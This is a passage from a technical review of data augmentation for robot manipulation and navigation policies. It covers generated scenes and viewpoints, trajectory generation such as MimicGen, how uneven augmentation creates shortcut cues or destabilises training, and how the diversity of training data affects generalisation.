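None of these edits adds a new route. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Take the Scenic Route*, suspected that the routes were part of the problem, because Room-to-Room uses shortest paths, which tend to pass through the same doors and corridors. To see how much an agent could gain from this repetition, they counted how often the training routes left each viewpoint in each direction. A program that ignored the instructions and always took the most common exit reached the goal 35% of the time in the training buildings, compared with 12% for a random walk and 66%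 for a trained agent that read the instructions.

Their remedy generates additional routes:

1. Start at a random viewpoint and choose a typical path length.
2. Wander at random without revisiting any viewpoint.
3. Discard the route if it ends within three metres of the start.
4. Have a second network, trained on the human instructions, write directions for the route.

| Extra training routes | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings | Gap (points) |
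|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 32.5% | 19.1 |
| Shortest paths | 54.0% | 33.8% | 20.2 |
| Random walks | 53.0% | 38.9% | 14.1 |

Adding more shortest paths barely improved performance in unseen buildings, while adding random walks raised it by 6.4 points without new images. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that low-level appearance causes much of the gap. An agent that has learned to leave a room by a certain door can use that habit only if it recognises the room, so recolouring the room and varying the routes both weaken the habit. A gap of 14 points remained.

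### Generated scenes for robot demonstrations

The first generative methods for real robots edited recorded images one at a time. GenAug and ROSIE, both from 2023, used image-generating models to add or replace objects, backgrounds and clutter. Editing each frame separately is slow, and a generated tablecloth may change pattern from one frame to the next or look different in two camera views.

Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, avoid this by generating each new scene once and reusing it for the whole demonstration:

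1. Mark the pixels that must not change. The robot's joint angles show where the arm is in each picture, and a segmentation model finds the objects named in the task.
2. Combine many frames to get a picture of the scene without the arm or the objects.
3. Have an image-generating model turn this into a new work surface and new surroundings.
4. Work out how these would look from each camera, including the moving wrist cameras, and paste the original arm and objects on top.

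In one experiment, π0.5 was fine-tuned to put a cup on a saucer, fold a towel and put a flower in a vase. One version used 1,793 real demonstrations, and the other used the same set with the scenes altered in half of them, so both had the same amount of data.

| Test | Real data only | Half altered |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| New stray objects | 18.0% | 45.3% |
| Steel work surface instead of wood | 50.7% | 67.3% |

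Each figure comes from 150 trials, with a standard error of about 4 points. The improvement with stray objects is far too large to come from chance variation between trials, but Tandon and colleagues trained only one policy per task on each dataset, so some of it could be luck in training. The gap between the familiar setting and the one with stray objects fell from about 49 points to 31. Even after augmentation, the robot got the flower into the vase in only 32% of trials with stray objects.

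The altered scenes probably didn't have to look real. Tandon and colleagues also tried filling everything outside the protected pixels with noise and similar distortions. In a separate comparison with longer training, this scored 52.0% with new stray objects, about the same as RoboEngine, an earlier generative method (53.3%). Augmentron scored 66.0%, but with a larger dataset. Much of the benefit seems to come from changing the background at all, which makes it useless as a cue.

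Changing the viewpoint is harder, because a program has to show parts of the scene that the original camera didn't see. Gottam and colleagues filmed each demonstration with five cameras and used a technique called Gaussian splatting to combine the images into a three-dimensional model of every moment, made of many small coloured blobs. They then rendered views from other angles, heights and distances, turning each of the 70 demonstrations per task into up to 100 with different views. The recorded movements stayed correct because only the viewpoint had changed.

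Gottam and colleagues trained SmolVLA on four real tasks and ran 100 trials for each result. It succeeded in 65.3% of trials from the camera position used in training, but in only 7.5% from random positions. Training with the rendered views raised success from random positions to 40.5%, recovering a little over half of the loss. VISTA, an earlier method that generates views from a single picture, brought no improvement on average. The team also found that objects sometimes vanished or appeared twice in VISTA's pictures.

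Adding more real cameras helped less than adding rendered views. On a pick-and-place task tested from random positions, the success rate was 6% after training on one camera, 24% after training on all five, and 40% when the rendered views were added. The rendered views came from the half-circle in front of the robot that the five cameras already covered. Gottam and colleagues leave views from outside that area to later work, so this is evidence about filling in between known viewpoints.

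This agrees with Xing and colleagues' smaller experiment, in which synthetic viewpoints made π0 less reliant on a planted viewpoint cue.

### Damaged images and changed motion

Every gain so far concerns what the agent sees or which routes it has practised. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) separated visual changes from changes in how the robot moves. Its simulated agents trained in 60 apartments and had to reach given coordinates in 15 others, using a colour camera and a sensor for position and heading. Without any visual or movement changes, their success rate in the new apartments was 98.8%.

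The researchers then either damaged the images the agent saw or changed the effect of its commands. To test augmentation, they trained another agent with random crops, shifts and colour changes. They also trained the original agent further, with rewards, under each kind of visual damage to see how much of its lost performance it could recover.

| Change | No augmentation | With augmentation | Trained on the change |
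|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | – |
| Narrower field of view | 42.5% | 71.7% | 72.9% |
| Out-of-focus camera | 75.9% | 81.3% | 97.2% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 88.4% | 96.5% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 23.9% | 91.8% |
| Drifts sideways when moving forward | 95.7% | – | – |
| Can't turn left, or can't turn right | 20.6% | – | – |

Augmentation helped most with the narrower field of view, where it worked almost as well as training on the narrower view itself. A narrow view looks much like a cropped picture, so the agent had in effect already trained on it. Augmentation recovered less than half of the performance lost to blur and cracks, which resemble none of the three transformations, and it made the agent perform worse when there was dirt on the lens.

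Chattopadhyay and colleagues didn't test augmentation against changes in how the agent moves, but there is little reason to expect it to help. Small changes hardly mattered, probably because the agent can detect drift with its position sensor and correct its course. When one turning command stops working, however, the agent has to do something new. Each command turns it by 30°, so if it can't turn left, it can turn right eleven times to face the same way. This wastes time in every training apartment, and recolouring the images doesn't give the agent a reason to learn it.

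A result with a depth camera supports this. When the lens was dirty, giving the agent undamaged distance measurements raised its success rate from 33.6% to 98.9%. When a turning command failed, the success rate was 20.6% with or without the depth camera.

To cope with altered physics, an agent needs to notice during the episode that its commands are having a different effect, as in Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention a common approach in which the agent trains on a wide range of physical settings and works out which one applies when it enters a new environment.

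Newer benchmarks for robot arms make a similar distinction, but between changes to what the robot sees and changes to how it must move. LIBERO-Plus tests seven kinds of change, including new camera angles and new starting poses, but none that alters the physics. Training on perturbed scenes helped much less with new starting poses than with new camera angles.

### Supplying a missing movement

Recolouring 100 demonstrations in 50 ways produces 5,000 episodes but still only 100 movements. If a new shelf is ten centimetres higher than any in the demonstrations, none of these movements ends at the right height. A network can sometimes interpolate between movements, for instance if it has seen both a lower and a higher shelf, but the extra colours add no information about how the movement should depend on the height.

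To get new movements without new human demonstrations, a program has to generate them. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, start from about ten demonstrations of a task and proceed as follows:

1. Cut each demonstration into segments that each involve one object, such as grasping the mug and then placing it on the shelf.
2. Set up a new scene with the objects in other places.
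3. For each segment, move the recorded path so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the object.
4. Join the segments, with a straight movement from the gripper's current position to the start of each.
5. Run the result and keep it only if the task succeeds.

Step 3 is a matter of geometry. If each pose (position and orientation) is written as a matrix, then

new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

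If the mug is 20 centimetres further right, the whole path moves right by the same amount. If the mug has also turned by 90°, the path turns with it, so the gripper still reaches the handle.

Mandlekar and colleagues generated 1,000 demonstrations per task in this way and trained policies from camera images. "Wider" and "widest" are tests with objects placed over larger or new parts of the table. Each policy trained on generated data with the same range of placements as its test.

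| Task | 10 human demonstrations | 1,000 generated | Generated, wider | Generated, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 11.3% | 90.7% | 73.3% | 49.3% |
| Threading a needle | 19.3% | 98.0% | 60.7% | 38.0% |
| Assembling three pieces | 1.3% | 82.0% | 62.7% | 13.3% |

The peg never moved in the human demonstrations for the first task, so the policies in the last two columns learned to reach places where no person had demonstrated the task. Policies trained on 200 generated demonstrations did about as well as those trained on 200 human ones. The figures slightly overstate performance because they use each policy's best score from any point in training.

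The method requires someone to specify the sequence of segments. The program also needs to know each object's pose while it generates data, though the finished policy doesn't. Finally, the original path relative to the object must still work in the new scene. A heavier mug or one with a thicker handle may need a different grip, which moving the old path won't provide. A path that works on an open counter may also hit a kettle on a crowded one.

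Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories*, create new training examples from recorded demonstrations. They scan a real scene, build a three-dimensional model of it, insert obstacles and use a planning program to find a path around them. They then render what the gripper's camera would have seen along that path, so that the images and the movement change together. The program changes the movement only up to the moment the gripper touches something, and keeps the recorded motion from there on.

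The task was to pick up a cup and put it on a plate with the handle pointing left. All 89 human demonstrations took place without obstacles. In 20 trials with obstacles in the way, the results were:

| Training data | Success with obstacles |
|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 5% |
| Plus new starting positions and the matching views | 10% |
| Plus obstacles and paths around them | 100% |

The policy in the second row was trained on thousands of extra episodes but hardly did better, because none of them showed how to avoid an obstacle. It had also never seen an obstacle in its training images, so the trial doesn't distinguish the effect of missing avoidance movements from the effect of unfamiliar images. But adding obstacles to the images without changing the paths would have taught the arm to move straight through them.

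Pan and colleagues also tested whether the recorded images need to change along with the actions. On a simulated task with new starting positions, changing only the actions raised success by 29 points on average, while changing both along the whole path raised it by 56. With a camera on the gripper, even a small change of position alters the view greatly.

*MESA* extends MimicGen to tasks that nobody has demonstrated, by joining segments of demonstrations from different tasks. For example, a recorded grasp of an apple and a recorded placement on a plate can become a demonstration of putting the apple on the plate. Its single-arm training set has 7,000 generated demonstrations of 70 tasks. After training on it, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of trials on those tasks, 46.7% on new combinations of familiar steps, and 26.4% on tasks with kinds of object absent from the training set. Without a comparison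 with a policy trained on human demonstrations alone, these figures show what remained difficult but not how much the generated data helped.

With new kinds of object, choosing the right one was a large part of the problem. *MESA* counts how often the robot completed a task that was possible in the scene but wasn't the one it was given. Of the tasks that π0.5 completed, 87.6% were the right one in the familiar test, compared with 44.1% in the test with new kinds of object. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model with no training on the benchmark, didn't have this weakness. On the two-armed version, it succeeded in 41.2% of trials on the 57 training tasks and 52.4% of trials with new kinds of object, compared with 18.6% for π0.5 on the latter. Generating more paths for the same objects wouldn't teach a policy to recognise a new one.

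Relabelling may be enough when the data already contains the movement and only the instruction is new. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) uses a vision-language model to cut long demonstrations into meaningful shorter tasks and write an instruction for each.

### Which remedy for which change

The table below matches each kind of change to the augmentation most likely to help. The figures come from different robots and tests, so they can't be compared across rows.

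| Change | Does the correct action change? | Suitable augmentation | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | no | altered brightness and colour, or varied lights in a simulator | 92.7% → 94.9% (Fei and colleagues, training on several changes at once) |
| Texture | no | generated surfaces and backgrounds | 50.7% → 67.3%, against 76.7% in the familiar setting (Tandon and colleagues) |
| Viewpoint | no, but its relation to the image does | views rendered from a 3D model | 7.5% → 40.5%, against 65.3% from the training view (Gottam and colleagues) |
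| Object position | yes | recorded paths moved along with the object | 73.3% and 49.3% on wider placements, against 90.7% on the usual ones (Mandlekar and colleagues) |
| Dynamics | usually | varied physics in a simulator, with a policy that can adapt during the episode | 20.6% with a failed turning command; no augmentation tested (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) |
| New task, familiar steps | yes | joined segments, or new instructions for old movements | 46.7%, against 62.8% on training tasks (*MESA*) |

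## How data augmentation can add irrelevant features or remove relevant ones

Data augmentation can make a policy worse by creating a new misleading cue, hiding something the robot needs to see, making training unstable, or pairing a generated image with an action that doesn't fit it.

### Altering one task more than another

Suppose a dataset has 100 episodes of putting a mug on the shelf and 100 of putting it in the sink, all in the same white-tiled kitchen. The tiles carry no information about the task. Someone then repaints the tiles green in 50 of the shelf episodes and leaves the sink episodes alone:

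| Task | White tiles | Green tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on shelf | 50 | 50 |
| Mug in sink | 100 | 0 |

To find out how much tile colour now reveals about the task, start with the uncertainty about the task and subtract what remains once the colour is known:

1. With two equally common tasks, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit.
2. Green tiles appear in a quarter of the episodes and always mean the shelf, so no uncertainty remains there.
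3. White tiles appear in the other three quarters, and two thirds of those episodes are sink episodes. The remaining uncertainty is −⅓ log₂ ⅓ − ⅔ log₂ ⅔, or about 0.92 bits.
4. On average, ¾ × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits remain, so tile colour carries about 0.31 bits.

A policy could now guess the task correctly from tile colour alone in 75% of episodes, up from 50%. In a real kitchen with green tiles, it might put the mug on the shelf when told to put it in the sink. If half the episodes of each task get green tiles, tile colour again doesn't help predict the task.

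A program that treats both tasks alike can still produce uneven data if someone filters its output. Suppose it paints the tiles green in half the episodes of each task, but 90% of the repainted shelf pictures and only 30% of the repainted sink pictures pass a quality check, and the rest go back to white tiles. Green tiles then appear in 45% of shelf episodes and 15% of sink episodes, so tile colour carries about 0.08 bits of information about the task. The extra viewpoints made MiniVLA's shortcut worse for a similar reason, because each one belonged to a single task.

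Synthetic pictures can bring back a cue they were meant to remove. Suppose every real picture of white tiles shows the shelf task, and someone adds synthetic pictures of the sink task with white tiles. The tiles alone no longer predict the task, but a policy that can recognise synthetic pictures can learn that white tiles mean the shelf task in real pictures and the sink task in synthetic ones. The real robot sees only real pictures, so the policy again uses white tiles to identify the shelf task. *From Fake to Real* (2023) describes this problem in image recognition, where two common ways of balancing a dataset with synthetic images left models biased by the combination of the original cue and whether the image was real.

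In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using synthetic images to remove links between objects and the gender of the person shown with them. They trained networks to name the objects in photographs. One dataset kept the real photographs and added synthetic versions only for the gender that each photograph didn't show. The other used a synthetic person in every image, for both genders. To measure the remaining bias, they hid the people in the test photographs and calculated the ratio between how often the model still predicted a man and how often it predicted a woman, which would be 1 for an unbiased model.

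| Network | Original photographs | Synthetic people for the missing gender only | Synthetic people for both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Swin-T | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The uneven dataset was better than the original but left much more bias than the even one. Using synthetic people throughout lowered object recognition accuracy by less than 1 point. None of the studies covered here includes the same comparison on a robot, so the size of the effect on robots is unknown.

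### Hiding what the robot needs to see

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the red block" and the scene contains a red block and a blue one. A program that recolours everything at random may turn the red block green, while the arm in the recording still reaches for it. The instruction then no longer identifies the correct block. If the red block was usually on the left, "reach left" may now fit the training data better than any rule about colour, so removing a relevant feature can make the policy more likely to learn a shortcut. Cropping can cause a similar problem by cutting the target out of the image.

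One remedy is to alter only the parts of the picture that don't matter. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, use the policy itself to find those parts:

1. Blur a small area of the picture around one pixel.
2. Measure how much the policy's action changes, divided by how much the picture changed.
3. Repeat across the picture (in practice, at every fifth pixel).
4. Protect the pixels with above-average scores and alter the rest.

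They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach or push a red brick. The alteration was an overlay, which blends the camera image half and half with an unrelated photograph. The table shows the average reward per episode:

| Task and scene | Small shifts only | Overlay on the whole picture | Overlay outside protected areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, training scene | 136 | 49 | 124 |
| Reach, new arm colour | 68 | 21 | 55 |
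| Reach, new platform colour | 0.8 | 24 | 89 |
| Push, training scene | 141 | 42 | 109 |
| Push, new arm colour | 88 | 21 | 60 |
| Push, new platform colour | 4 | 34 | 95 |

Protecting the important pixels recovered most of the training reward lost with the full overlay, and it helped a great deal when the platform changed colour. When the arm changed colour, the policy trained with small shifts alone still did best, though scores varied a lot between runs. In separate tests on other simulated robots, protecting randomly chosen patches made training worse on some tasks, so the benefit depends on which pixels the method protects.

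The gains don't close the generalisation gap. In a driving simulator, Yuan and colleagues' agent covered 100 metres in 52% of drives in the training weather, but in only 8% to 18% of drives in four kinds of new weather. The best comparison method did so in 1% to 9% of drives in the new weather.

Using the policy to find important pixels is also circular, because the policy may already rely on irrelevant ones. De Haan and colleagues describe a policy that brakes when the dashboard light is on. Blurring the light would change that policy's action a lot, so the method would protect the light from augmentation and preserve the shortcut.

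EAGLE, the method introduced in *Efficient Training of Generalizable Visuomotor Policies via Control-Aware Augmentation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), avoids this circularity. It learns a mask by comparing consecutive frames. The area inside the mask must contain enough information to predict the action between the two frames, and a penalty keeps the mask small. EAGLE alters only what lies outside the mask. It also trains the policy to copy an expert that receives the simulator's exact state instead of images, so the alterations can't affect the expert's actions.

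The table shows average returns over seven simulated control tasks. The hard test replaces the background with real-world videos.

| Training method | Training scene | Easy new backgrounds | Hard new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlay | 628 | 319 | 105 |
| Overlay everywhere | 468 | 431 | 257 |
| Overlay outside the mask | 703 | 613 | 509 |
| Overlay everywhere, with expert | 827 | 719 | 441 |
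| Overlay outside the mask, with expert | 889 | 833 | 761 |

Without an expert, the indiscriminate overlay lowered the return in the training scene by 160 points but more than doubled it on the hard backgrounds, so a lower training score does not by itself show that augmentation was a mistake. With the expert, removing the mask lowered the return by only 62 points in training but by 320 on the hard backgrounds, so a small drop in the training score does not rule out serious harm to generalisation.

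EAGLE's mask may work better for these tasks than for the mug-shelving arm. The arm's movement between two frames can reveal the action, so a small mask might include the arm but leave out a mug the arm hasn't touched yet.

### Making training unstable

In reinforcement learning, extra variation can disrupt training even when every altered picture still shows everything that matters. Many algorithms learn Q(s, a), the expected total reward, by moving their estimate towards a target:

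target = reward now + γ × highest estimated Q in the next situation

where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The target comes from the network's own estimates. If the program randomly alters the picture of the next situation, the network may value that situation at 10 on one occasion and 7 on another. The estimate then follows a target that keeps moving, and its errors feed into later targets.

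Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identify this as one of two problems. The other is that altered pictures can dominate training before the agent has learned the task at all. Their remedy, SVEA, calculates the target from the unaltered picture and trains the network to match it on both versions of the current picture:

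loss = ½ (Q(s, a) − target)² + ½ (Q(altered s, a) − target)²

The part of the agent that chooses actions trains only on unaltered images. It still benefits from augmentation because it shares its image-processing layers with the part that estimates Q.

SVEA was tested on a simulated robot arm, with images augmented by a filter with random weights that strongly distorts colours and textures. The test scenes had different camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds from the training scenes.

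| Task and scene | Small shifts only | Plus random filter | Plus random filter, with SVEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, training scene | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| Reach, new scenes | 60% | 77% | 89% |
| Push, training scene | 76% | 13% | 72% |
| Push, new scenes | 26% | 12% | 48% |

On the reaching task, the filter lowered training performance but improved success in new scenes. On the harder pushing task, it lowered both. SVEA recovered nearly all of the lost training performance with the same network, so the network had enough capacity to handle the altered images, and the main problem was how the algorithm used them.

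SVEA doesn't always prevent instability. Yuan and colleagues found that its training could diverge in their brick tests, where it was the method that overlaid the whole picture.

Large pretrained robot policies can fail even more abruptly. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, took two VLAs that had already learned LIBERO's Spatial tasks by imitation and trained them further by reinforcement learning. Such training uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The table shows average success on five kinds of visual change from LIBERO-Plus:

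| What received altered images | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Actor and critic, overlay | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Actor only, overlay | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Critic only, overlay | 81.7% | 66.0% |
| Critic only, shifts | 78.9% | 76.0% |
| Critic only, overlay and shifts | 75.9% | 69.0% |

The robot practised with unaltered images. In the runs where the actor received altered images, the algorithm used them to re-evaluate the actions the robot had taken during practice. Grooten and Vanschoren think the altered images made the actor favour too many bad actions, so the algorithm's limit on large changes blocked too much of each update.

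Each configuration ran only once, to save computing time. The collapse happened in all four runs that altered the actor's images, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gains of 8 and 10 points are less certain, because noise was measured by testing the same trained model twice, which doesn't cover differences between training runs. Earlier research on small networks found that altering the images for both parts worked best, so advice on augmentation may not carry over between kinds of model.

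The benefit of an augmentation does not always carry over between tasks. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that no single augmentation was best across the Procgen games. Ninja and Jumper look rather similar, but colour jitter worked best on Ninja and a random filter worked best on Jumper.

In imitation learning, the training target is the recorded action, which stays the same however often the program alters the picture. Learning can still suffer if an alteration hides the object that the action depends on.

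### Do navigation agents memorise augmented routes?

A network could also memorise the extra examples. *Anticipating the Unseen Discrepancy for Vision and Language Navigation* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) says that earlier augmentation methods for navigation "try to memorize augmented trajectories" and ignore how conditions shift in unseen buildings.

Their own method, DAVIS, also alters images. It trains the agent to choose similar actions for different versions of the same view, and it adjusts part of the agent on each test example before the agent acts, without using the correct route. These are the success rates on Room-to-Room for their stronger base agent:

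| Agent | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 72.5% | 59.9% | 12.6 |
| Plus consistency training | 74.5% | 62.2% | 12.3 |
| Plus adjustment at test time | 80.5% | 67.2% | 13.3 |

DAVIS improved success in unseen buildings by about 7 points, but these experiments don't show that earlier agents had memorised augmented routes. If DAVIS worked by stopping such memorisation, one might expect the gap in success between seen and unseen buildings to shrink, but it grew slightly. With the weaker base agent, it grew from about 8 points to 11.

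To test directly whether agents memorise augmented routes, researchers could compare an agent's success on the augmented routes it trained on with its success on new routes through the same buildings. They could also start the agent at the beginning of an augmented route, give it directions to somewhere else, and see whether it follows the old route. Lu and colleagues ran neither test, comparing only seen with unseen buildings. Yu and colleagues' random-walk routes also improved success in unseen buildings, which would be hard to explain if agents only memorised such routes.

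### Generated videos with the wrong actions

Since 2025, many researchers have generated whole robot videos instead of editing recorded ones. A video model takes a picture and an instruction and generates a video of a robot doing the task. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, then estimates which actions would have produced the movement. The video may show a mug rising even though the gripper closed beside it, or the estimated actions may be wrong even if the video is realistic.

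*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls this mismatch between videos and actions the main failure mode of such data. It notes that a video can show a successful grasp without containing the forces and contacts needed to achieve it. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, says that more visual variety helps only while the pictures and actions still correspond.

In *RoboCurate*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) labelled 400 generated examples by hand and found 27 in which the video was accurate but the actions didn't match it. A vision-language model that judged only whether the video looked physically plausible rejected one of the 27 (3.7%). Their own filter rejected 19 (70.4%). It replays the estimated actions in a simulator and uses a trained classifier to check whether the simulated robot moves like the one in the video.

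They then pretrained a policy on real and generated data, fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations per task, and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks:

| Pretraining data | Success |
|---|---|
| Real data only | 15.4% |
| Plus generated data, unfiltered | 22.7% |
| Plus generated data, filtered by how the videos look | 22.8% to 23.0% |
| Plus generated data, filtered by replaying actions | 29.3% |

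Even the unfiltered data helped, so here the errors reduced the benefit but didn't cancel it. Filtering mattered much less when the policy had more demonstrations. With 1,000 per task, filtering raised success only from 34.0% to 34.6%.

Errors are more costly when a policy has little or no real data to correct them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded-Dreamer*, trained policies for seven real-robot tasks entirely on generated demonstrations. They replayed each one in a simulated copy of the scene and checked whether the task succeeded. In one example, the generated video showed success, but the replay failed because the gripper was in the wrong place. They then varied how many of the training demonstrations had passed this check. The figures below are averages over the seven tasks, with 20 trials each:

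| Demonstrations that passed | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 55% |
| 80% | 33% | 42% |
| 50% | 21% | 24% |

If the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, some of the decline comes from having fewer good ones. But removing a fifth of the good demonstrations is unlikely to lower π0.5's performance by 13 points by itself, so the bad ones probably did harm too.

Replay can reveal that the gripper missed the mug, but not failures caused by physics that the simulator leaves out.

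### Choosing what to randomise

Defenders of augmentation can reply that these are failures of bad augmentation, and that a careful designer can avoid them. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) gives this idea a precise form. It divides the features of an input into four groups, where a domain is a place or source of data, such as one kitchen:

| Feature | Helps predict the right answer? | Varies between domains? | Possible robot example |
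|---|---|---|---|
| x_obj | yes | no | where the mug is relative to the gripper |
| x_d:robust | yes | yes | how high the shelf is in this kitchen |
| x_d:spu | no | yes | tile colour |
| x_noise | no | no | grain in the camera image |

Generic augmentation varies only x_noise and may leave the misleading features alone. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that differs between domains, including useful features. Targeted augmentation randomises only the misleading ones:

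A(x) = f(x_obj, x_noise, x_d:robust, x′_d:spu)

where f builds an input from its features and x′ is a new random value. For wildlife photographs, the method pastes animals onto new backgrounds, but only onto backgrounds from places where the same species occurs, because habitat is a useful clue to the species. The robot version would repaint the tiles and leave the shelf where it is. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) builds on the same division.

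Augmentation can help without completely removing a misleading cue. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) added a cue to pictures of cats and dogs, in one position for cats and another for dogs. Randomly moving the cue improved accuracy even when the cat and dog positions didn't overlap, apparently because the cue became harder to learn.

Recent robot results support the reply, at least for changes in appearance. *RoboAug* (2026) reports 93.3% success with its region-based method under new backgrounds, stray objects and lighting, compared with 79.8% without augmentation. In *Seeing Realism from Simulation* (2026), success stayed at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the usual setting and improved in changed settings. On a tape-stacking task with new backgrounds, for instance, it rose from 4 to 7 out of 10. Jiang and colleagues varied backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting in their generated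 data. After training on this data, π0.5 succeeded in 49% of trials in changed scenes, compared with 16% after training on real demonstrations from a narrower setting.

In these cases, the irrelevant features were easy to name in advance. A designer can often identify them by asking whether an expert would act differently if a feature changed. But the answer can depend on the instruction. A block's colour is irrelevant to "pick up the block" but essential to "pick up the red block", and one dataset may contain both instructions. Surface appearance can matter too, since shine may be the only visible sign that a mug is wet and needs a firmer grip.

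Training data that covers enough places can help identify misleading features. A feature that goes with one action in some kitchens and a different action elsewhere is probably misleading. Comparing places doesn't help with a cue that never varies in the data, such as a kettle that always stood below the shelf.

Grooten and Vanschoren recommend choosing the augmentation that most resembles the change a model handles worst, such as shifts for a model that is weak on new camera angles. They identified those weaknesses with LIBERO-Plus, the same benchmark they used to measure the improvement. A designer who follows this advice needs one set of changed scenes for choosing the augmentation and another for the final test.

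So the reply is mostly right about uneven alterations, unstable training and mismatched actions, which a designer can look for without knowing anything about the test kitchen. But deciding which features to protect requires knowledge of the task, which the training data may not provide.

### Checks a practitioner can run

1. After all filtering, count how often each alteration occurs with each task, object and direction of movement. The proportions should match. Do the same for real and synthetic pictures.
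2. Show people the altered pictures and instructions without the recorded actions, and ask which object the robot should take and where it should put it. If they can answer from the original picture but not from the altered one, the alteration has hidden something relevant.
3. Replay a sample of the actions in a simulator, or draw the gripper's path on the altered pictures. Look most closely at the moments when the gripper touches something.
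4. Train with and without augmentation, several times each, and test both versions in the original scene and in scenes with one factor changed. If success falls in the original scene, try weaker alterations or, in reinforcement learning, unaltered images for the targets and the actor. If that doesn't help, check again for hidden targets.
5. Pair each new background with a task it rarely accompanied in training. If the robot does the background's usual task and not the one in the instruction, the augmentation has probably created a shortcut.

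## Trials in real homes and the effect of more varied training data

Data augmentation gets more training data from the demonstrations a robot already has. Recording new ones in new places takes much more work, and is worthwhile only if 50 demonstrations in a new kitchen teach the robot something that 50 more in the old kitchen would not. In the simulated tests, adding environments helped more than adding examples. Evidence from real buildings is scarcer, because someone has to carry the equipment into each one.

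### More places or more demonstrations

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, separately varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations. People recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which is far easier to move around than a robot arm. The team then ran more than 15,000 real-robot trials, testing the policy only in places or with objects absent from the training data.

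Most of the work used two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad, facing forward. Testers scored each step out of three and divided the total by the maximum, so scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit. They tested several policies side by side and chose at random which one ran next, to keep their expectations from affecting the scores.

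Lin and colleagues used three datasets for each task: 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. Every object or place had a little over 100 usable demonstrations. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or places, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations.

The policies adapted more easily to new objects than to new places. With only 8 training objects, they scored above 0.8 on unfamiliar objects in the familiar place, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. Scores in new places rose more slowly as the number of training places grew. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, and training on half the demonstrations worked about as well as training on all of them. Adding places still helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, which is the clearest evidence here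 that variety matters more than quantity.

The improvement roughly followed a power law,

1 − score = β × X^α

where X is the number of training places, objects or place–object pairs, β is a constant and α is negative. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 in new places with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. The policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, so each halving of the shortfall takes nearly four times as many pairs. Nobody has tested that prediction, and the curve rests on six points. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that six points are too few to estimate a floor, meaning a level of error that more places would never remove. Their formula assumes there isn't one.

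They also looked for the point where more demonstrations stopped raising scores. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off at totals of 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. For comparison, Open X-Embodiment has about 4,500 episodes per scene, though these cover many tasks. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16.

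Their recipe is therefore 32 places, one object in each, and 50 demonstrations of each object. They tried it on two further tasks, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. The table gives full success rates from 40 trials per task, five in each of eight new places, with two new objects per place:

| Task | Success rate | Standard deviation across places (points) |
|---|---|---|
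| Pour water | 85.0% | 19.4 |
| Place the mouse | 92.5% | 9.7 |
| Fold a towel once | 87.5% | 17.1 |
| Unplug a charger | 90.0% | 14.1 |

With only five trials in each place, chance alone would produce standard deviations of about 12 to 16 points, so these figures don't show that some places were harder than others.

Giving each place its own object probably does little harm here, although it links the two perfectly and the planted-cue experiments suggest that such links can be risky. Each policy learns only one task, so it can't learn to pick the task from the place. With several tasks, collectors would have to vary the places independently of the tasks.

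Varied demonstrations were not enough by themselves, either. The policies used DINOv2, an image network that had already learned general visual features from a large collection of pictures. Lin and colleagues changed how they trained this network and kept the water-pouring demonstrations the same:

| Image network | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fully trained with the rest of the policy | 0.90 |
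| Pretrained, then adjusted with a low-cost method | 0.72 |
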